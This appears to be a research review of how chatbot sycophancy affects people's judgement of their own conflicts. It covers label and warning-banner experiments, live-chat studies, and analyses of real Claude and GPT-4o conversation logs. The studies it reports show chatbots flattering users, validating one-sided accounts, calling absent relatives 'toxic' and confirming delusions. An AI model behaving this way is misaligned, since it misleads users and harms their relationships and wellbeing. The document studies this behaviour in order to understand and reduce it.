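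On seven- or eight-point scales, participants who thought a person had replied rated the reply 0.64 points higher in quality than those who thought an AI had, and rated the adviser 1.09 points higher in moral trust, meaning belief in the adviser's integrity. They were also more willing to go back to that adviser. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement affected them just as much. This concerns Cheng and colleagues because it means that telling users they are talking to an AI won't protect them. It is also evidence against the idea that a chatbot's agreement influences people because they have extra respect for machines.

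The 1.55 in the table appears to be the effect under one of the two labels. The average over both labels was 1.53, so the two effects must have been almost the same. The interval around the 1.55 extends about a third of a point either way. The margin on a difference between two such effects is about 1.4 times as wide, so the result doesn't rule out a difference between the labels of up to roughly half a point.

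If the chatbot's agreement had counted twice as much as the person's, the effects would have been about 1.0 for the person and 2.0 for the chatbot, a difference well outside that margin. The experiment therefore rules out a doubling, but not an advantage of up to about 40 per cent for either source.

Some participants may also have doubted that a person wrote such neutral, tidy prose, which would have shrunk any real difference between the labels' effects. But the gap in moral trust suggests that many believed the labels. The experiment did find that agreement swayed people more if they considered the adviser objective, which is relevant to the perception version of the claim.

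### Live advice from a chatbot or a stranger

Maier and colleagues let the chatbot and human advisers in their study write freely, although chatbots and people write very different things. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The researchers truthfully told everyone what kind of adviser they had. Those with an adviser stated a provisional amount before the chat. The final sample of 572 includes the human advisers.

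| | Chatbot | Stranger | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Confidence in the decision | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 |
| Conversations in which the adviser affirmed the person's actions | 87% | 47% | – |
| Rated trustworthiness of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |

None of the differences in donations or confidence is statistically significant, but participants saw large differences between the advisers. They found the chatbot more trustworthy (*d* = 0.92), more rational (*d* = 0.98) and more convincing (*d* = 0.91), and they noticed that it was more inclined to agree with them.

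The study also gives a human baseline that doesn't come from Reddit. Chatbots still affirmed people far more often than the strangers did, so the finding that they agree more does not depend on argumentative forum users. But Maier and colleagues' doubts about Reddit look justified. Clear disapproval outnumbered clear approval by about three to two in the Reddit answers, while only 3 per cent of the strangers, and none of the chatbots, challenged the other person's actions. About half the strangers neither affirmed nor challenged, and many of them wrote very little. Part of the difference between the strangers and the Reddit users probably comes from the topic, since keeping most of a lottery prize is less provoking than most of what people confess to on an advice forum.

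Donations are a poor measure of what agreement does, because the chatbot could have made every participant much surer of their plan without changing the average donation. They therefore can't show that all this affirmation did no harm. The result shows that neither adviser talked people into being noticeably more or less generous, and even that estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation, the true difference between the two groups could be anything from £8 less with the chatbot to £3 more.

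Confidence is the better measure, and it was almost identical in the two groups, although the chatbot group received far more affirmation. This is only weak evidence against a strong effect of the chatbot's agreement. The share of conversations in which people were affirmed was 40 percentage points higher with the chatbot, so if each affirmation, from either source, raised confidence by 10 points, the chatbot group would end up 4 points more confident on average. The margin of error on the difference in confidence is about 5 points, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. The study also didn't record how confident people were before the chat.

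People trusted the chatbot more in the live chats but the supposed human more in the label experiment, probably because the two studies compared different things. Cheng and colleagues changed only the name on a reply, so their result reflects what people think of AI as a source. In the live chats, the chatbot wrote eight times as much as the human strangers, gave more facts about the charity and justified its recommendations more often, so people were also rating fuller advice. Only 64 per cent of those with a human adviser believed that the adviser was human, but the difference in trust remained when the researchers looked only at those who did.

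If that is right, people start with a slight bias against the chatbot, but what it writes more than makes up for it. The woman may well trust the chatbot more than a stranger on a forum who types "you were right, she sounds awful". The chatbot's three balanced paragraphs would have the same advantage over that comment if a stranger had written them. A developer could not remove that advantage by reminding her that she is talking to software.

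Chatbots can also influence actual decisions more than people do. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two invented index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers, whom the researchers paid to steer participants, were significantly less effective.

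This is the best evidence that a chatbot's word can count for more than a person's. But the chatbots and the people wrote their own arguments, so it's unclear whether the source or the arguments made the difference. The chatbots were also recommending a fund, not endorsing a choice someone had already made. Maier and colleagues cite two experiments that didn't find the same advantage. In one, advice to behave dishonestly worked equally well from an AI and from a person. In the other, people acted more generously on advice from a person than on advice from an AI.

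### Labels on advice about money and morals

Only a few experiments include an online community as a third source. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 Americans read advice for fictional people with money problems, such as credit card debt. The researchers wrote each piece in three styles, those of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts and recommendation the same. Some participants saw the correct label, some saw none and some saw a wrong one.

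The style of the advice mattered more than its label. Participants preferred the planner's style to the AI style on nine of ten ratings, and on eight of ten when the advice was unlabeled. Correct labels added little, but AI-style advice seemed better in quality and better suited to the situation when it was falsely labeled as something other than "AI" (*d* = 0.42 for both).

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) appears to analyse the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. Compared with no label, an "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable, while "AI" and "online community" labels made no significant difference. The "online community" label slightly increased people's willingness to follow the advice, and the "AI" label did not increase it significantly. The paper does not test these two labels against each other,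 so it does not show that people are more willing to follow advice labelled as a forum's than advice labelled as a chatbot's. In a final task, 47 per cent of participants ranked the planner's style first, 29 per cent the forum's and 24 per cent the AI's. Only 7 per cent said that the displayed source had influenced their ranking.

Kapadia and colleagues gave participants one reply, styled and labeled as a forum post, without any votes, which also leaves out much of what makes a forum persuasive. On r/AmITheAsshole, the woman would see hundreds of strangers voting. They would all rely on her account, but each would add a separate opinion on whether it is acceptable to hang up on a sister, whereas a chatbot gives only one.

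Moral advice is closer to the quarrel. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 Americans whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing him, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". Only some of the advice included an argument. The table shows the share who then said it was right to push him.

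| Source and form of the advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 |

Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference in how much participants followed advice from ChatGPT and from a moral adviser, and any difference in the figures favoured the moral adviser. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice gave it less moral authority than others gave the moral adviser, but they found the same advice more plausible when it came from ChatGPT. In the label experiment by Cheng and colleagues, too, people thought less of the AI in one respect but followed it about as much.

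The verdicts given without reasons most resemble validation. Adding reasons made no significant difference to either source's influence. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that settles it and find their reasons afterwards. If so, the woman might accept "you were right" from almost anyone, because it lets her stop worrying about the phone call.

The experiment dates from May 2023 and used ChatGPT answers from December 2022. Its age matters less than it would in a test of what chatbots can do, because the researchers fixed the text in advance, but people may regard chatbots differently now. The larger problem with applying either experiment to the quarrel is that both show how people respond to advice, but not what happens when a source confirms something they already believe. The financial advice was for fictional people, and the researchers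 did not ask participants for their own view of the trolley dilemma before advising them.

### What a test with real friends would need

The human advisers discussed so far have been strangers, experts or anonymous forum users, but in a few studies people compared chatbots with those close to them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), after a week of asking models for advice, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend (*d* = 0.62), a subject expert (*d* = 0.66) or an acquaintance (*d* = 1.26). According to PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky compared people's trust in an AI financial adviser with their trust in a romantic partner, and found that a human-like name made the AI seem more trustworthy. Comfort and trust affect whom people ask but, as the label experiment showed, they are a poor guide to how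 much the answer influences them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* comes closest to including a real friend. In one of its experiments, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, then discussed a personal situation with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make their confidant understand (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (*d* = 0.26). This suggests how a chatbot could do more damage than a friend without having more authority. If the woman feels she has talked enough, she may not call the friend who would have asked what her sister said. But the experiment didn't include any responses from the confidants, so it can't show how much their agreement would have counted.

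It isn't clear that chatbots agree more often than friends do. A close friend might take someone's side nearly every time. Maier and colleagues cite research showing that people often shape their advice to fit what the listener already thinks, and friends have more reason than strangers to do so.

An experiment could test whether a chatbot's agreement counts for more than a person's. Each participant would write an account of a real, unresolved quarrel, rate from 0 to 100 how far they were in the right, and name a friend willing to take part. The friend would read the account and write two short replies using only information from it, one supporting the participant and one opposing them. Participants would then read one of the replies, chosen at random and attributed to the friend, a stranger or a chatbot. Another group would get no verdict, so that the researchers could measure the effects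 of agreement and criticism separately. Everyone would then rate again how far they were in the right, before the researchers told them who had actually written the reply.

Two weeks later, the researchers could ask whether participants had contacted the other person, which matters more than a number on a scale.

Such a study would have to be large. Comparing only the friend with the chatbot would take about 2,300 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference a quarter as large as the effect of agreement itself. This assumes that answers would vary as much as they did in the label experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Adjusting for the initial rating might roughly halve the number of people needed.

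If the friend's agreement moved people more, that might be reasonable, because a friend may know things that aren't in the account. But if the chatbot's agreement moved people more than the stranger's did, they would be crediting the chatbot with knowledge it doesn't have.

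## Is perceived authority what makes agreement harmful?

In the label experiment by Cheng and colleagues, agreement influenced people about equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI, but its effect varied with how objective they thought the adviser was. On average, agreement raised people's sense of being in the right by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. With each additional unit of perceived objectivity, that effect grew by 0.72 points, and agreement reduced people's willingness to make amends by a further 0.52. If the woman thought her adviser one unit more objective than the average participant did, agreement would raise her sense of being in the right by about 2.3 points, compared with about 0.8 if she thought it one unit less objective.

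This is the best evidence for the perception version of the authority claim. In the experiment on warm and machine-like wording, agreement was also more convincing to people with a favourable attitude to AI in general.

However, participants rated the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, so they may have called it objective because they liked its verdict.

### Agreement can make an adviser look objective

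An extreme example shows how this could produce the same statistical pattern. Suppose half the participants rate themselves 5 for being in the right, the other half rate themselves 3, and the replies change nobody's mind. Everyone calls an adviser objective if it shares their view and biased if it doesn't. The table shows the average rating in each group.

| | Reply agrees | Reply disagrees | Apparent effect of agreement |
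|---|---|---|---|
| People who call the adviser objective | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| People who call the adviser biased | 3 | 5 | −2 |

A researcher would find a strong interaction between agreement and objectivity, even though no reply had any effect. In the real experiment, the researchers assigned agreement at random, so it clearly influenced people. But any tendency to judge advisers in this way would inflate the 0.72.

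It can be reasonable to judge an adviser by whether it agrees with you. Suppose the woman is 80 per cent sure that she was right to hang up. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge, which is right nine times in ten, or a poor one, which is right half the time. A good judge would then agree with her 74 per cent of the time, and a poor one 50 per cent. If the chatbot agrees, her confidence that it is a good judge should rise from 50 to 60 per cent, and if it disagrees, fall to 34 per cent. After it agrees with her on five separate matters of this kind, she should be 88 per cent confident that it is a good judge. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would earn the same trust without judging anything, and its sixth agreement would influence her more than its first.

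Experiments on political conversations confirm that agreement has this effect on a chatbot's reputation. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total, and *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, another with a chatbot instructed to question them, and a third with the model in its default state. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

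People viewed the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though the agreeable ones had been instructed to take their side. One explanation is what psychologists call naive realism. People assume they see the world as it is, so they think anyone who sees it differently must be prejudiced.

The agreeable chatbots also changed people's opinions slightly. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that they made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control conversation did. Default GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the results for the agreeable version may overstate the model's effect on ordinary users.

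A third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated validation from evidence by having only some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots supply facts. The agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

This suggests that the persuasion came mostly from one-sided evidence. Perceived objectivity might have contributed, because a biased selection of facts is more convincing if it looks like a fair summary, but Rathje and colleagues did not vary perceived objectivity separately. A chatbot also has far more facts to select from about gun control than about a phone call between two sisters.

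### When people see through agreement

Agreement doesn't always make a chatbot seem more trustworthy or competent. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to conflicts at work and in private life at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic". About a thousand people rated the replies. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell as the praise became stronger. Ratings of sycophancy increased most sharply between the affirmative and the sycophantic replies.

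The fall in trust was clearest for conflicts at work. It was milder for some personal conflicts, and in quarrels about relationships the most effusive replies seemed warmer than the merely sycophantic ones. Someone reading about another person's quarrel may also notice flattery more easily than the person receiving it. That caveat also applies to the work of Rehani and colleagues, whose participants read other people's conversations with chatbots. These readers thought worse of chatbots that seemed obsequious and better of those that seemed excited, but their opinions of the chatbots were not consistently related to uncritical agreement.

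Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested agreement and flattery on people discussing their own opinions. They had 224 Americans talk to a chatbot about self-driving cars. Half the chatbots adapted to the participant's stance, for instance by giving sceptical participants only the risks. The others gave both sides throughout. Within each half, some chatbots praised the participant and some kept a neutral tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7, by answering questions such as whether it was pretending to please them.

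| Tone of the chatbot | Adapts to the user's view | Gives both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it came with compliments, but agreement in a neutral tone made it seem more authentic than an even-handed discussion did. Trust was higher when the chatbot seemed more authentic. If this is right, people are least likely to notice the kind of agreement the woman received, a calm, orderly answer that took her side.

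The evidence is weak, though. The difference between the two patterns is statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), but neither row appears to show a significant difference by itself, based on a rough calculation from the standard errors. Participants also barely noticed the compliments, rating the complimentary chatbots only 0.16 points higher for warmth and praise than the neutral ones. Authenticity is also only a rough proxy for perceived objectivity, because a chatbot can seem sincere without seeming objective.

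If agreement builds trust, people should trust a chatbot less when it agrees less. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees. The researchers first tested the versions on 1,591 disputes, each told from both sides, and counted how often each version cleared both parties. Then 200 people each discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

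| Version of the model | Cleared both parties | Discussions after which the person's opinion changed | Discussions after which their confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Objective" | 19% | 36% | 14% |
| No special instructions | 25% | 38% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 41% | 36% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 63% | 39% | 10% |

People trusted the "objective" version about half a point less, on a five-point scale, than the one without special instructions. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the chatbot's manner along with its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone.

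Despite the lower trust, opinions changed about as often with the "objective" version as with the others, and confidence fell more often than with the default version. This is only weak evidence that trust matters little, because there were only about fifty people per version, the overall difference in how often confidence fell was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests, and the versions said different things. An adviser with less authority could easily have as much influence as one with more if its objections were better.

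### Warning people that the chatbot flatters

A better test would keep the chatbot's behaviour the same and change only what people think of it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. Its 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. In every conversation, the model had instructions to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified.

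The groups differed only in the banner shown above the chat. One group saw no banner, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Participants then rated the chatbot, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), with 95 per cent intervals for the last two rows.

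| Measure | "AI, not human" | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Moral trust | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of returning | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
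| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both explicit warnings made the chatbot seem less objective and less trustworthy, but neither significantly changed how people judged their own conduct. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people perceive a chatbot and how much it influences them. If they are right, that gap counts against the view that a chatbot's agreement is harmful because people see it as an authority.

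They cite a similar result from *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which Marvel and Ju found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

The title's "but not its influence" is stronger than the results justify, however. The researchers decided before the experiment to call a warning ineffective only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For feeling in the right, the intervals for the two explicit warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so those results are inconclusive by the researchers' own rule. For willingness to make amends, only the longer warning meets the standard for being ineffective.

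### Was the change in perception large enough?

Even if perceived authority is what makes agreement harmful, a small change in perceived objectivity should produce only a small change in influence. The 0.72 from the label experiment gives an idea of how small.

That figure is in points on the seven-point scale of being in the right, since the other coefficients in the paper match the raw differences between groups. The article does not give the unit of the objectivity rating, which could be one standard deviation or one point on a seven-point scale. If it is one standard deviation, a drop of 0.11 should lower people's sense of being in the right by 0.72 × 0.11, or 0.08 points. Judging by the width of the intervals, ratings in these experiments had a standard deviation of roughly 1.65 points, so 0.08 points is a *d* of about 0.05. If the unit is one point, and ratings of objectivity had a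 standard deviation of 1.5 points, the predicted *d* is about 0.07.

Even these figures may be too high. The 0.72 measures how objectivity changes the difference between agreement and criticism, and some of it may come from people taking an objective critic more seriously. That effect would not apply in the warning experiment, where everyone received agreement. If the 0.72 were half due to agreement and half to criticism, the predicted *d* would be between about 0.02 and 0.04. It would be even smaller if some of the 0.72 reflects people calling an adviser objective because it agreed with them.

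The researchers designed their experiment to detect a *d* of 0.15, with about 650 people in each group. They would have needed about 6,300 in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.05. The observed changes of 0.08 and 0.09 are a little larger than the perception version predicts, but they are also compatible with no effect.

Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 standard deviations, which is statistically significant. The feeling of being in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09, neither of which is significant. These drops are almost the same size, so the supposed gap between perception and influence is hard to see.

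The practical case against relying on banners is stronger. In the earlier live chat by Cheng and colleagues, agreement raised people's sense of being in the right by 1.03 points compared with criticism, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The longer warning produced a reduction equal to about a seventh of that difference, and at most a third. The share could be larger if much of the difference comes from criticism making people humbler. Even so, a user who reads the banner will probably keep most of the confidence she gained from the flattery.

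The warnings about ChatGPT's political bias had more effect than this. But they gave people a reason to reject a chatbot that contradicted them, whereas people who heed a warning about flattery have to give up a verdict they like.

It also doesn't tell them what to believe instead. Unlike the informed users in the simulations, the woman learns only that the chatbot may flatter her. If she ignores its agreement, she returns to her original opinion, which may already have been that she was right. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people readily accept that others are prone to bias but doubt that they are themselves.

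### What disclosure laws require

Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiment partly because lawmakers have become interested in warning labels. They cite California's SB 243 and New York's S9051B as examples.

California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. It also has rules for minors and for conversations about suicide. S9051B, a bill from New York's 2025–2026 session, goes beyond disclosure. According to its title, it prohibits AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

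The Californian notice resembles the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. That is unsurprising, since the banner didn't mention flattery and, like the one in the British policy experiment, probably told participants little they didn't already know. The legal notice may still serve its purpose of stopping people from mistaking software for a person, but lawmakers can't expect it to protect people from unwarranted agreement. The researchers also tested only adults, while much of the legislation is about children, who may respond differently.

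### Influence through feeling understood

Perceived authority may not be the main reason agreement influences people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may affect people through feelings such as being understood, validated and cared for. The warnings changed how objective people thought the chatbot was but did not change those feelings. If so, the woman could know that the chatbot flatters people and still feel better about the phone call because the chatbot seemed to understand how tired she was.

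Research on flattery by businesses offers some support. In 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta had people read a shop's leaflet that complimented their sense of style and invited them to buy something. People who had time to think rated the shop lower because its motive was obvious. Their quick reactions remained more favourable and better predicted what they did later. Warned users could similarly have two opinions of a chatbot, one that they report on a questionnaire and one that affects what they do.

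The comparison is limited because Chan and Sengupta studied what people thought of the flatterer, whereas the harm in the sisters' quarrel comes from what the woman thinks of herself. A customer can like a shop for calling her stylish without believing that she is.

Other results count against the explanation, or at least limit it. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. In the wording experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm reply was no more convincing than a machine-like one. The second result is not decisive, because a machine-like reply can still make someone feel that their side has been heard.

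The warnings also don't show that chatbots influence people through their feelings. They changed feeling understood by at most 0.07 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11, so the effects on the two measures were not very different. Participants also rated both after the conversation, so becoming surer that they were right may have led them to rate the chatbot as more understanding and more objective.

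A third possibility, which depends on neither authority nor feeling, is that the chatbot supplies reasons. If it mentions that the woman had visited the hospital three times that week and her sister hadn't gone at all, that fact counts in her favour whoever raises it, and a banner doesn't make it untrue. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The woman would come away with more arguments for her own side and no more for her sister's, and distrusting the chatbot would not give her the missing ones.

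### An experiment that assigns authority

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly vary how objective participants think the chatbot is before it replies, and shift that perception by much more than 0.11 standard deviations.

As in the proposed test with real friends, participants would first describe a quarrel and rate how far they were in the right. They would then read a short summary of the chatbot's record on disputes that both parties had described to it. Some would read that it nearly always reached the same verdict whichever party told the story, and others that it often told both parties they were right. Chatbots do better on some sets of disputes than on others, so researchers could choose two sets that make both summaries true. They would give everyone the full record at the end.

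Participants would rate the chatbot's objectivity immediately after reading the description, before they knew its verdict.

Each person would then receive one of three replies, which would agree with them, criticise them or take no side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used the same three types in two of its studies and checked both the wording of the replies and how participants perceived them. This check is essential for the neutral reply because readers often take it as approval. The replies would have to be identical under both descriptions.

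Half the replies of each type could also open with two sentences acknowledging that the quarrel must have been painful, without saying who was right. If feeling understood is what persuades people, this opening should make them surer of themselves even when the reply takes no side, and the chatbot's record should make little difference. If the perception version is correct, agreement should raise people's ratings more when the chatbot has a record of impartiality. If the reasons in the replies are what persuade people, neither the record nor the opening should matter much, and replies that give no reasons should have far less effect.

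The sample size needed depends on how much the descriptions shift perceived objectivity. Suppose they shift it by a full standard deviation, and the 0.72 applies per standard deviation and is entirely causal. Then about 1,000 people, spread over the six combinations of record and reply, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the gap between agreement and criticism depends on the chatbot's record. If half of the 0.72 comes from people calling agreeable advisers objective, the study would need about 4,000. A small pilot should come first, because the main study would waste money if the descriptions shifted perceived objectivity as little as the banners did.

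Critical replies matter as much as agreeable ones. If chatbots' reputation for impartiality makes both more persuasive, then teaching people to distrust chatbots would also make them less likely to listen when a chatbot advises them to apologise.

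## What do records of real conversations show?

Most of the experiments lasted a few minutes, and researchers usually decided whether the chatbot would agree. In records of real conversations, people bring their own problems to a chatbot, sometimes for weeks. These records show how often users openly defer to the chatbot and what else happens in those conversations, but they can't show how the same words from a friend would have affected the same person.

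### How often users defer to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they used software to read the conversations. A small model discarded those of little relevance, such as most coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

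One scale, reality distortion potential, measures how far a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. It rates potential because researchers can rarely see what a user ended up believing. The rating is mild if Claude lets a minor error pass, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes things up. Confident claims about what someone else thinks or feels also count. The rating would go up if Claude told the woman that her sister "definitely" meant to hurt her, but not if it said "she may have been tired." Two similar scales cover users who hand over their moral judgements or their personal decisions.

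Authority projection is one of four "amplifying factors" that the researchers expected to make distortion more likely. Its rating depends on what users say about Claude's standing compared with their own. "You're the expert on this" is mild, repeatedly telling Claude "you know better than me" is moderate, and "I submit to your wisdom completely" is severe. A user who silently follows every suggestion is rated "none", as is one who asks for Claude's opinion twenty times without calling it superior.

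Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for each level.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over moral judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over personal decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential is rare, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases daily. Personal topics carry more risk, with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three distortion scales, compared with under 1 per cent for software development.

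Sycophantic validation was the most common way beliefs became distorted, while outright invention was rare. The distorted beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. In one group of conversations, which closely resembles the sisters' quarrel, users asked whether they were wrong or selfish in a family conflict, and Claude called their relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side.

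The severe rates are sensitive to small errors. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe for reality distortion, half of the severe cases would be false alarms. The researchers checked its ratings against a person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time, but 50 conversations are far too few to reveal an error that rare.

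A more basic problem with the ratings for authority projection is that they include conversations in which users did not defer to Claude. Among 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, but the next most common pattern was users ordering Claude to call *them* "Master". Some of the other conversations involved role-play. The figure of 1 in 3,900 is therefore a poor estimate of how many people regard Claude as their superior.

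It also misses trust that users don't express. If the woman privately considers Claude an impartial judge but never says so, she counts as projecting no authority. A few users did express such trust, and "you're my neutral point", a phrase from one group of conversations, is about the closest the study comes to evidence of perceived objectivity.

### Why deference and distortion go together

Conversations with authority projection were more likely to be rated moderate or severe on one of the distortion scales. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on Claude's words in a way they regretted. Among conversations with at least moderate distortion potential, these signs were more common when each amplifying factor was more severe, and the link was strongest for authority projection and attachment to the chatbot.

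This is what one would expect if authority multiplies harm. But the researchers observed who deferred to Claude rather than assigning people to defer, so several other causes could produce the same pattern.

Some of the link is probably built into the definitions. The statement "I only trust your ethical guidance" is an example of severely handing over moral judgement, but it also declares Claude's authority. The definition of severe reality distortion includes the user rarely pushing back, so some conversations may have scored high on distortion partly because the user was deferential. The same model also produced both ratings from the same transcript.

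Conversation length could create a link between deference and distortion even if their definitions didn't overlap. Suppose each message has a 1 per cent chance of containing a deferential remark and, independently, the same chance of containing a distortion. Each then has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a conversation of 10 messages, and an 87 per cent chance in one of 200. If half of all conversations are short and half are long, distortion appears in 79 per cent of those with a deferential remark and 20 per cent of those without one, although neither affects the other.

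A user in the middle of a breakdown may be more likely both to say "tell me what to do" and to arrive with an implausible belief. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Conversations with vulnerable users also tended to show more distortion.

Finally, the validation may come first and lead to the deference. In the experiments on political conversations, people judged agreeable chatbots to be unbiased. A user whom Claude has agreed with for a hundred messages may start saying "you know best". Researchers could rule out some of these explanations by comparing conversations of the same length on the same topic and checking whether the deference or the distortion appeared first. This would not rule out the effect of a crisis that began before the conversation.

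### What users think of these conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whichever of the three scales was used. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's words against their own judgement, for instance by sending a relative a message it had drafted. Some of these users wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

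Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs continued to rate their conversations favourably. That makes sense, because someone who wrongly concludes that her sister is a narcissist may never find out she was wrong, whereas someone who sends a cruel message soon sees the reply. A developer who relies on ratings will therefore learn of some harms and miss others. However, people who leave ratings aren't typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so the ratings don't show that people liked the distortion itself.

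Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model rewards such replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to validate a false belief or take over a decision, and had the preference model choose among up to 32 replies to each. Its choices did not substantially change the share of replies that validated the belief or took over the decision. At least on these prompts, the preference model did not favor such replies, though users appear to, and it did little to discourage them.

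### Chat logs from people with delusions

The Claude study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person through months of use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from 19 people who were psychologically harmed by chatbot use, according to them or their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and the chatbot's supposed sentience was a main theme in about half the logs. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

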